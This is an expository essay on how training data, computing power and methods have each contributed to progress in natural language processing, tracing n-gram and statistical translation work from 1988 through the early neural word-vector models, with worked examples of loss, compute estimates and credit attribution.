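# Data, computing power and methods as drivers of progress in language processing

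## What data, computing power and methods each contribute to a language model

Natural language processing is the field of computer science that tries to get computers to do useful things with human language, such as translating text, answering questions or transcribing speech. Its systems have improved enormously since the late 1980s, when statistical methods began to spread from speech recognition to work on written text. Over the same decades, researchers gained more text for systems to learn from, most of it eventually from the web, more computing power to use for the learning, and more methods for turning both into a working system. Researchers have disagreed about which of these mattered most. The answer matters in practice because, if progress comes mainly from computing power, whoever owns the most of it will tend to stay ahead, whereas rivals can often copy a better method or a better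 way of choosing text at much lower cost.

### Learning from text without labels

Language models are central to the field today. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In the book's simplified example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

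The unit of text for a language model is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. In the textbook's example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

A modern language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. At each position in a text, the training program gives the network the preceding tokens and checks the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made this probability higher. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which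 a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake.

Next-token prediction needs no hand-made labels, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. Jurafsky and Martin call such training self-supervised for this reason. Until about 2019, the usual way to build a language system was to have people label examples by hand, for instance by tagging thousands of film reviews as positive or negative, and then train a program to reproduce the labels. Next-token prediction can use any text as people wrote it, and the web holds a great deal of it.

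To predict well what comes next in millions of passages, a network has to reflect regularities about categories, arithmetic and literary history as well as grammar. For example, it has to give a high probability to "flowers" after a mention of roses, dahlias and peonies, to "2" after "The square root of 4 is", and to "Virginia Woolf" after a question about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Developers call training on this prediction task pretraining. Post-training is everything they do to the model afterward, such as training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for correct solutions.

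### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of success in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ],

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came at position i. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball", treat each word as one token, and let the first word be given. The probabilities below are invented.

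| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| chased | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| ball | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.73. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.73, or about 5.6. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five or six equally likely tokens at every step. A model that doubled each of the four probabilities would have a loss of 1.03 and a perplexity of 2.8. Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

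Researchers compute these figures on text kept out of training, because a model can score well on text it has memorized. The figures also depend on the rules for cutting text into tokens, so a comparison between two models is reliable only if both use the same rules and test text.

Loss has recently become a public measure of the most advanced models. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. A gain made entirely in post-training therefore leaves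 the pretraining loss unchanged. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) also distinguishes predicting tokens from solving tasks, but remarks that performance on one still tracks performance on the other well. Loss is the most consistent measure available for most of the subject's history, but test scores have to supplement it for recent models.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers write it C and count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A simple approximation links it to the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model processes in training, D:

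C ≈ 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives an estimate of about 6N operations per token to train a model with N parameters. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so computing a prediction takes about 2N operations. Working backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N.

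Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on a little more than 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take more than 1,100 years, so developers spread the work over thousands of processors.

The multiplier of 6 is a conventional approximation. It omits the computation needed to relate each token to the tokens before it, which is small for large models with short contexts but grows as the context lengthens. Empirical studies put the true multiplier at about 5 to 8, according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training. Some newer networks use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters, as defined in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).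 An error of a third in either direction matters little when the computing power used for training has grown by many powers of ten.

The formula matters for dividing credit between data and compute. Because D is one of its factors, training the same model on twice as much text necessarily takes twice the compute. But compute can also double without any new text, since going through the same text a second time doubles both D and C.

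### What belongs under each heading

Data varies in amount, quality and fit to the task, and each can change without the others. Amount is measured in tokens. Quality is partly a matter of judgment. Developers of open models start mainly from Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots by a nonprofit of the same name, and then remove duplicate pages, adult content, and menus and other repeated boilerplate. They may also score documents by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books. Jurafsky and Martin report that such filtering generally improves performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that shows the effect of fit. On general science tests, further training on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text helped a large model about as much as a fivefold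 increase in training compute would have. On mathematics tests, it helped more than a 67-fold increase would have.

Compute grows when chips improve, or when developers buy more of them or run them for longer. The largest AI experiments used about 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributes part of that growth to the steady improvement of chips and the rest to higher spending and the use of many chips in parallel. Only the improvement of chips is technical progress in the ordinary sense, and much of the remaining growth came from decisions to spend more money.

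Methods include the architecture (the design of the network), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), and the rest of the training recipe, such as how large each adjustment should be at each stage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also count how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens as part of methods. That seems right, since a better division improves the model without new text or chips.

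Methods and data are harder to separate. A program that filters web pages is a method, but it improves the corpus, the collection of text used for training. Writers often avoid the problem by putting both under one heading.

### Compute-equivalent gain and software progress

Five points on a science test, a lower perplexity and a better translation have no common scale. Davidson and colleagues convert such improvements into compute by a procedure with four steps:

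1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the improvement up to that higher level.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new recipe is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match its performance. Suppose an old recipe using 10²¹ operations produces a model that answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly, and a new recipe raises this to 66 percent with the same compute. If the old recipe would need 5 × 10²¹ operations to reach 66 percent, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

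Software progress expresses the same idea as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the new recipe reaches 60 percent with only 2 × 10²⁰ operations, software has cut the requirement to a fifth. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, counts both better data and better algorithms as software progress. It warns that the common name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer, because much of the improvement may come from data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better methods. Effective compute is the compute actually spent multiplied by the gain from software. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold growth in operations and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. Their evidence on efficiency came largely from image recognition.

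The unit is convenient, but a single figure can mislead because the gain varies between tests. InstructGPT is a version of the GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other tests, but found no gain on many tests. The gain can also be scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute. In that case, a gain measured on small models is a poor guide to the gain on large ones.

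Some savings in training compute depend on compute already spent on another model. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. This more than thirtyfold saving doesn't count the compute used to train BERT.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

Parameters, text and compute each improve a language model more when the others are plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably when parameters and data grow together, but that returns diminish when only one of them grows. In their experiments, a model eight times as large needed about five times as much text to avoid a penalty. It makes little sense to ask how much of that model's performance comes from its size and how much from the text, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a field's area comes from its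 length.

The contribution of methods is also hard to separate from those of data and computing power. Some methods are valuable mainly because they make more computing power or data usable. Epoch AI gives two examples, training on human preferences and training in step-by-step reasoning. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, but became very important for much larger successors. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement is due to the method and how much to the scale that made it work. The unit of measurement also affects how credit is divided. When Hernandez and Brown imagine "scaling up" an old model as the standard of comparison, they give it more parameters and data along with more computing power, so any gain from the extra text counts as a gain from computing power.

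Suppose a team replaces an old method and a small corpus with a new method and a large one, and records the percentage of test questions its system answers correctly with each combination of method and corpus.

| | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 45 | 80 |

The total improvement is 40 points. If the team changes the method first, the score rises from 40 to 45, and adding the data then raises it to 80, so the method gets 5 points and the data 35. If the team adds the data first, the score rises from 40 to 50, and changing the method then raises it to 80, so the data gets 10 points and the method 30. The method's share is one eighth or three quarters depending on the order, and both calculations are correct. Of the 40 points, 25 appear only when both changes are in place, and the table gives no basis for dividing them between the method and the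 data.

Researchers often try to answer such questions by ablation, which means removing one component from the finished system and measuring how much performance drops. Here, removing the new method lowers the score by 30 points and removing the extra data lowers it by 35. These drops add up to 65 points, more than the full improvement of 40. Adding each change alone to the old system gives gains that total only 15 points.

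In this table, the change added last gets the larger share because the two changes reinforce each other. When improvements overlap, the change added first gets the larger share. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes to the design and training of small networks one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined compute-equivalent gain of 21.7, but the measured gain from the combination was 7.9. Some of the changes evidently had overlapping effects, so whichever of them was added first would have been credited with the shared gain. A Shapley decomposition averages over all possible orders, but it is a convention for dividing the joint part and still requires a number in every cell.

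Past models rarely give us the numbers needed to separate these contributions. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, by an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and developers adopted new methods and larger corpora over the same period. There are therefore many examples of old methods with little data and new methods with much data, but few of old methods with much data or new methods with little. Epoch AI points out that we cannot tell from existing models what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, tenfold with the techniques of its time. Finding out would require an experiment that few can afford to run at that size.

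## From small text collections to the web, 1988–2012

### Counting in place of hand-written rules

Until the late 1980s, most researchers working on computer translation or sentence analysis wrote the rules by hand. Linguists compiled dictionaries and grammars, and programmers turned these into software. Speech recognition researchers had already turned to statistics. At IBM, a group led by Frederick Jelinek estimated from samples of text which words tend to follow which, and used the estimates to choose between words that sound alike. In 1988, members of the group proposed a similar approach to translation.

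Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) reported the first results in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. They wrote that the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested statistical translation in 1949 and that researchers had soon abandoned the idea on theoretical grounds. The IBM group believed that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and large corpora were readily available.

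Given a French sentence f, their system looks for the English sentence e that is most probable as its translation. Bayes' theorem splits this probability into two parts:

P(e | f) ∝ P(e) × P(f | e).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(e) comes from a language model and is higher for word sequences that look like English. P(f | e) comes from a translation model and is higher when the English words could have given rise to the French ones. The language model can be trained on any English text, but the translation model needs sentences paired with their translations, which are much rarer.

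The sentence pairs came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires to be kept in both English and French. The group obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French, and extracted about three million sentence pairs. The pairs did not show which words corresponded, so the training program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It computed the probability of each possible matching of words, used those matchings to re-estimate the translation probabilities, and repeated the cycle. The most likely translations it found for "the" were "le" and "la". For "hear" it gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

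The group limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words to keep the translation test manageable, but the translation model still had 17 million parameters, which the group estimated from 117,000 sentence pairs. The system translated 73 new French sentences, 5 percent of them exactly as the official translators had and 48 percent acceptably by the group's own criteria. Correcting its output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the translations from scratch. The group used only about 1 percent of its data for the translation model and 10 percent for the language model, and expected some improvement from using more.

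*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) set out the theory in full. The work had become the center of a quarrel between "rationalists", who built on linguistic theory, and "empiricists", who relied on statistics. Wilks (1993), who sided against IBM, thought the quarrel silly. He wrote that "we are all empiricists" in the sense that anyone working on translation has to care about success.

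Most corpora of the time were small. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, trace their growth from one million words in the Brown corpus of the early 1960s to eight million in the COBUILD dictionary project by the early 1980s. Work on the 100-million-word British National Corpus began in 1988. When corpora first attracted attention at the field's main conference, in 1989, many people doubted that such messy objects belonged in the discipline.

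### N-gram models and unseen word sequences

The language models of this period were almost all n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, ignoring everything earlier. A bigram model looks back one word and a trigram model two. The simplest way to estimate a trigram probability is to divide one count by another:

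P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂).

Training an n-gram model mostly means counting word sequences. If "cup of" occurs 500 times in a corpus and "cup of tea" 150 times, the estimated probability of "tea" after "cup of" is 0.3.

A language model can predict text much better when it uses more of the preceding words. For their 1,000-word translation task, Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 78 with a bigram model and about 9 with a trigram model they were preparing. They remarked that the second figure also showed that the task was very simple. In another test, they split short English sentences into words and had a trigram model find the most probable order. It restored 24 of 38 sentences exactly.

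But longer sequences are also rarer. Yuret (2006) estimates in *Using Google as Language Model* that English has about 100,000 distinct words, which allows about 10 billion bigrams and 10¹⁵ trigrams. Most of these are nonsense, but any corpus lacks many that are good English. Rosenfeld (2000) reports in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* that a third of the trigrams in new articles from one newspaper did not occur in 38 million words of its other articles. The simple ratio gives each of these unseen trigrams a probability of zero.

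Researchers therefore adjust the estimates, a practice known as smoothing. As Chen and Goodman (1999) explain, smoothing methods raise low probabilities, such as zeros, and lower high ones. Many back off, using a shorter sequence when the longer one is missing or rare. The method that worked best, named after Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney, also changes how the shorter sequences count. "Francisco" is a common word, but it nearly always follows "San". A model that has backed off to single words shouldn't assign "Francisco" a high probability after some other word merely because it is common. Kneser–Ney smoothing instead bases the probability on the number of different words that a word has followed, which is small for "Francisco".

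### Where more text was expected to stop helping

By 2000, researchers had been training n-gram models on more and more text for twenty years. Rosenfeld concluded that the growing supply of online text had improved language models dramatically, but that the improvement was leveling off. According to an informal estimate from IBM, bigram models stopped improving appreciably within several hundred million words, and trigram models were likely to do so within a few billion. Some domains already had that much text. Rosenfeld was sure the web would keep growing exponentially, but did not expect this to improve existing models much.

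The estimate applied to models with a fixed n, but the benefit of more data depends on the method. Once a trigram model has good counts for most of the trigrams it is applied to, most of its remaining errors occur because it uses only the previous two words. A model that uses the previous four words can still improve with text that no longer helps the trigram model, though it needs more storage.

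The kind of text also mattered. Rosenfeld reports that 2 million words of transcribed conversations were much better for modeling casual telephone conversations than 140 million words of television and radio news. By some estimates, adding another million words of conversation would have helped more than adding 30 million words from other sources. A model trained on text from the Dow Jones news service had twice the perplexity when tested on text from the same period from the Associated Press, a very similar service.

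Better methods had a mixed record, partly because of limited computing power. Researchers at IBM had tried decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the previous 20 words. Training took many months and lowered perplexity by only 4 percent compared with a trigram model. Maximum entropy models, which can combine many kinds of evidence in one formula, did far better. One reduced perplexity by up to 39 percent and speech recognition errors by up to 14 percent. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb was that a perplexity reduction of 30 percent or more over a good baseline was both significant and rare. But training maximum entropy models required so much computation that it was sometimes infeasible.

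Rosenfeld thought it ironic that the most successful models used almost no knowledge of language. An n-gram model would work as well on arbitrary symbols, and most models treated "bank" as no closer to "loan" than to "Brazil". Jelinek, the leading advocate of statistical methods, had called in 1995 for researchers to put language back into language modeling. He and Chelba did so in *Putting Language into Language Modeling*, with a model that analyzes the grammar of the sentence so far to predict the next word. Rosenfeld recommended building in human knowledge as a starting assumption that enough data could override. The expectation in 2000 was that the next large gains would have to come from linguistics.

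### Banko and Brill's billion words

A year later, Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, came close to the opposite view. They wanted a better grammar checker and asked how best to spend a limited amount of time on it. They could modify existing learning algorithms, look for new ones, or design more sophisticated features. Before trying any of these, they decided to see what would happen if they trained an existing method on much more text (Banko and Brill, 2001, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*).

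The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". The experimenter hides the word in a sentence, and the program has to restore it from the context. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Earlier work had nevertheless used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, and tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that were not in the training text. They averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

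They compared four learners. Winnow and the perceptron adjust the weights they give to clues in the context after making mistakes. Naive Bayes combines the clues as though they were independent. The fourth, a memory-based learner, only looks up the words on either side of the gap. To choose between "then" and "than" in "rather ___ wait", it checks which occurred more often between "rather" and "wait" in the training text. If neither occurred there, it uses the preceding word alone, then the following word alone, and finally picks whichever of the two candidates is more common overall.

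Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the curves were roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by about the same amount. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper from the same year with a slightly different set of learners, Banko and Brill show how easily a small experiment could mislead. When they plotted accuracy only up to a million words, the curve for winnow seemed to be flattening, and a reader might have concluded that more text would help little. Yet the worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. With 10 million words, the trivial memory-based learner beat all the others trained on one million.

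The ranking of the learners also changed. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the learner that did worst at a million improved significantly with more data. People often cite the experiment as evidence that data matters more than algorithms. It shows this for one task, but the changed ranking shows that the choice of algorithm still made a difference at a billion words. The memory-based learner used only the two neighboring words, which limited what it could learn from more text. The result undermines the comparisons that filled the field's journals, in which one system slightly outperformed another on a small standard corpus, because the ranking might change on a larger one.

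Banko and Brill also examined the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57 percent to sparse context, where an informative word had not appeared in the training text. More data might correct these errors. Another 42 percent came from contexts where nearby words were not enough to identify the right word, such as "you're" rather than "your" in "It's like you're king of the hill". More text would help with these only if the method could use more of the sentence.

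Most language tasks need examples labeled by hand, so Banko and Brill tested two ways to reduce this work. In active learning, a program picks the examples it is least sure of and a person labels them. For a fixed number of labeled examples, accuracy rose as the pool to pick from grew. They also tried having the program label text itself. They trained ten versions of naive Bayes on a million correctly labeled words, used them to label the rest of the corpus, and added to the training data the examples on which all ten agreed. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

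| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2 | 81.8 |
| The same, plus agreed labels from 10 million words | 96.2 | 83.4 |
| The same, plus agreed labels from 100 million words | 97.2 | 82.7 |
| The same, plus agreed labels from 500 million words | 95.9 | 82.5 |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8 | 90.2 |

Training on a thousand times as much correctly labeled text cut errors by about two thirds for "then" and "than" and by nearly half for "among" and "between". Labels that the program made itself gave small gains, which shrank or disappeared as it added more. Banko and Brill suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because the program chose only examples it was sure of. Most of the benefit of a large corpus therefore depended on correct labels, which this task, unusually, provided without hand labeling.

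Banko and Brill advised putting more effort into enlarging annotated corpora and less into comparing learning techniques on small ones. To show that larger annotated corpora were not out of the question, they gave hypothetical estimates of the cost of a billion words with grammatical tags. Checking every tag by hand would take 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour. If a program could pick out exactly the tags that were wrong, the cost would fall to about $2 million, and if each correction also fixed nine similar errors, to $200,000.

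James Curran and Miles Osborne responded in 2002 with *A Very Very Large Corpus Doesn't Always Yield Reliable Estimates*. They estimated the probabilities of single words, the simplest quantity one can estimate from a corpus, as the corpus grew to a billion words. Many of the estimates settled, but some never did. A word tied to a particular topic or news event can be common in one stretch of text and almost absent from the next, and more text of the same kind may not even this out. Curran and Osborne concluded that researchers had to improve the statistical model as well as the corpus. Their result doesn't contradict the rising accuracy curves, since a program can choose correctly between two words with only rough probabilities.

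### The web as a corpus

By the early 2000s, the web was an obvious source of more text. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette used counts of common words on the search engine AltaVista to estimate that it gave access to about 77 billion words of English in March 2001, more than 700 times the size of the British National Corpus. They regarded this as a lower bound because AltaVista covered only a fraction of the web. They estimated that Google gave access to roughly two trillion words in all languages in 2003. The phrase "deep breath" occurs 732 times in the British National Corpus, while a search engine found it on 868,631 pages in 2003.

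The extra text was valuable because most words are rare. The British National Corpus, with a hundred million words, provides ample evidence about the 10,000 most common words of English, but most of the vocabulary occurs in it fewer than 50 times. Rare words and combinations of words often do not appear at all. In 2003, Frank Keller and Mirella Lapata addressed this problem by sending pairs of words to search engines and using the number of hits as a count. The web counts correlated closely with corpus counts for pairs found in a conventional corpus, and they also correlated with people's judgments of plausibility for pairs missing from it. Summarizing such work, Kilgarriff and Grefenstette wrote that models based on a very large amount of noisy data beat estimates that used sophisticated smoothing on smaller, cleaner corpora.

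Hit counts could help with translation too. A dictionary gives several English equivalents for each part of the French phrase "groupe de travail". Of the possible combinations, "work group" had 148,331 hits on AltaVista and "labor cluster" had 21.

Linguists objected that nobody knew what the web was a sample of. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette conceded that it represents nothing but itself, but added that the same is true of other corpora. They preferred to ask whether a given corpus was good for a given task. In 2007, Kilgarriff's *Googleology Is Bad Science* attacked the use of search engines as a source of language data. Search engines report the number of pages rather than the number of occurrences, and their figures are estimates that can change from one day to the next. They also limit how many queries a researcher may send, and they don't distinguish the noun "plant" from the verb. Since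 a company can change its search engine without saying how, nobody can repeat an experiment that depends on it. Kilgarriff proposed that researchers download and clean web pages themselves. Common Crawl later took over much of the downloading.

Google had met part of the need in 2006 by releasing counts of all but the rare sequences of up to five words in about a trillion tokens of public web text. Researchers anywhere could now work with counts from a corpus a million times the size of the Brown corpus, though not with the text itself. Methods still mattered, because standard smoothing worked badly without the rare sequences. Yuret (2008) designed a smoothing method to suit the counts. On the Brown corpus, it gave a perplexity 31 percent lower than a basic version of Kneser–Ney smoothing applied to the same counts, which is a large gain by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb.

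### Two trillion tokens and "stupid backoff"

Google's own researchers could use the text itself. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues built n-gram models from as many as two trillion tokens. The largest contained about 300 billion n-grams, far too many for one computer.

They divided the work with MapReduce, Google's system for running one computation on many machines. Each machine counts the n-grams in its own portion of the text, and the system then collects all the counts for a given n-gram on a single machine. The finished model is also spread over many machines. Their 2008 patent application of the same title describes dividing the model so that a machine can calculate the fallback value for an n-gram from data it already stores. Fetching counts over a network during translation is slow, so the program collects many requests and sends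 them together.

Kneser–Ney smoothing fits this arrangement badly. It needs additional statistics about how many different words each word follows, and it has to adjust the probabilities so that they add up to one. Brants and colleagues replaced it with a cruder rule that they named Stupid Backoff. If the full sequence occurs in the training text, the score of a word is the plain ratio of counts. If not, the program drops the earliest word of the context, tries again, and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty α, for which they used 0.4. For a four-word sequence,

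S(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃), if the sequence w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ occurs, and

S(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃) = 0.4 × S(w₄ | w₂ w₃), if it doesn't.

Take the context "missed the last" and three possible next words, with invented counts.

| Next word | Longest sequence found | Ratio of counts | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | missed the last train | 300 / 1,000 = 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
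| ferry | the last ferry | 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0.00016 |
| tram | last tram | 6 / 200,000 = 0.00003 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.0000048 |

The scores for all possible next words don't add up to one, so they are not probabilities and can't yield a proper perplexity. They are enough for a translation system, which only has to compare candidate sentences.

With little training text, Kneser–Ney smoothing gave clearly better translations than Stupid Backoff, but the gap narrowed as the text grew. One reason is that a larger corpus contains more of the word sequences that the program looks up, so the program backs off less often and the rule for backing off affects fewer words.

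The cruder method also took much less computing time. On 400 machines, building a model from 31 billion tokens took about 8 hours with Stupid Backoff and about two days with Kneser–Ney. The largest model took a day on 1,500 machines, and the team did not build a Kneser–Ney version of it. They gave up some quality at any given size to build a larger model than Kneser–Ney allowed with the machines and software they had. In this sense Stupid Backoff was an advance in method, although it performs worse than Kneser–Ney on the same small corpus.

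Brants and colleagues measured translation quality by BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations by people. In a later tutorial, *Distributed Language Models*, Brants and Xu (2009) reported nearly constant improvements with each doubling of the training text, even at two trillion tokens. The leveling-off that Rosenfeld had described for bigrams and trigrams was therefore not a general limit, as the Google models used sequences of up to five words. However, each doubling requires as much new text as all the previous steps together.

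All the additional text was in the target language. The translation model still needed translated pairs, but the language model could learn from any English text on the web. Because the language model needed no labels, scaling it up was much easier than having people annotate a billion words, which Banko and Brill had proposed.

The results also depended on computing power at every stage. Even in Banko and Brill's companion study, one of the five learners could not run on more than 100 million words. Few university groups in 2007 had 1,500 machines to spare for a day, whatever text they could download. Model size could also matter independently of the text. In the talk *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, Google researcher Chelba (2017) reports a perplexity of 190 for a trigram model that kept only 15 million n-grams, and of 132 for one that kept 7.7 billion. A model with 12.7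 billion n-grams of up to five words reached 108. Speech recognition errors fell along with perplexity.

Smoothing could still matter with large corpora. In 2013, Chelba and others introduced a benchmark with about a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than researchers had usually worked with in 2000. On this benchmark, Kneser–Ney smoothing did better than an older method due to Slava Katz, with a perplexity of 67.6 against 79.9, a reduction of 15 percent. Both models used sequences of up to five words and had about the same number of parameters.

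### Simple models with a great deal of data

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) is the best-known statement of the case for data. Its title is borrowed from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on the surprising success of simple mathematics in physics. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira observed that language has resisted such treatment, and that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. In a post announcing the article, Pereira (2009) summarized its advice that researchers should stop acting as though their goal were to write extremely elegant theories, and should instead accept complexity and make use of data.

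"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", a 2009 paper by three Google researchers, discussed why speech recognition and translation had been the great successes of statistical language processing. Both tasks are much harder than sorting documents by topic, which requires a program to produce only a little information about each document. But people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons. Parliaments and news agencies publish translations, and broadcasters caption their programs, so the web is full of examples of the input and output that a system should learn to match. Hardly anybody diagrams a sentence's grammar except in a classroom or for a research project, so a parser has to learn from examples that someone has paid for.

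Halevy and colleagues admitted that Google's trillion-word corpus was in some ways worse than the Brown corpus. It came from unfiltered web pages full of incomplete sentences and spelling errors, and it had no annotations. They argued that its size made up for these drawbacks, because a model can memorize how people use a great many specific phrases. Much of what people write consists of expressions that are individually rare but collectively common, and general rules tend to miss them. They concluded that a simple model with a lot of data will beat an elaborate model with less. This conclusion fits n-gram translation well, but it doesn't cover the case where both models have the same data. The smoothing results suggest that better methods can still bring substantial gains in that case.

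*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* ends by advising researchers to choose representations that can learn from unlabeled text, which is far more plentiful than labeled text. It advises against relying on people to annotate the web by hand, as supporters of the "Semantic Web" hoped to do by adding machine-readable descriptions of meaning to pages. One critic, who writes the blog Stefano's Linotype, objected in a post quoted by SmartData Collective that this presented structure and statistics as rivals. Google's own success rested on the hyperlink, a piece of machine-readable structure that people put into web pages by hand. The objection seems fair, but page authors add links because links are useful to them and their readers, much as parliaments publish translations, so the example also supports the advice to look for data that people already produce.

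Noam Chomsky disagreed more deeply with the whole approach. In 1957 he pointed out that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. A model based on what people have said would rule out both equally, he argued, although any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. At an MIT symposium in 2011, he granted that statistical models had achieved some engineering success but denied that they amounted to science. He thought it strange to count predicting data without analyzing it as success, since someone could film what happens outside a window and forecast the next scene quite well without learning any physics.

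Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the 2009 article, replied in a 2011 essay. He argued that accurate prediction is a large part of science and that a theory of language has to account for what people actually say. Many facts about language are matters of degree, which a model with probabilities can represent but a strict division into grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cannot. The two men were partly answering different questions. Chomsky wanted to know how people are able to learn and use language, and a table of 300 billion n-grams explains very little of that. Norvig was right that the usefulness of a translation system doesn't depend on the answer.

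In 2000, Fernando Pereira showed that a statistical model trained on newspaper text gave the grammatical sentence in Chomsky's 1957 example a probability about 200,000 times higher than its reverse. A plain table of counts would have had zeros for both, but this model assigned words to classes it had derived from the text, so what it learned about one word also applied to similar ones.

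## Neural networks and graphics processors, 2010–2017

### Sharing between similar words

By the early 2010s, researchers could train n-gram models on trillions of words of English, but this did little for tasks where suitable text was scarce. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) pointed out that speech recognition depends mostly on good transcripts of speech, which often ran to only a few million words. For many languages, translation researchers had at most a few billion words.

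N-gram models treat words as unrelated symbols, so they cannot use similarities between words. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with the sentences "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room". Anyone who understands the first can tell that the second is just as plausible, but the two share only the word "in", so n-gram counts from one help very little in predicting the other. Grouping words into classes, as in Pereira's model of 2000, helps somewhat. Bengio and colleagues instead gave each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers that can record many kinds of similarity at once.

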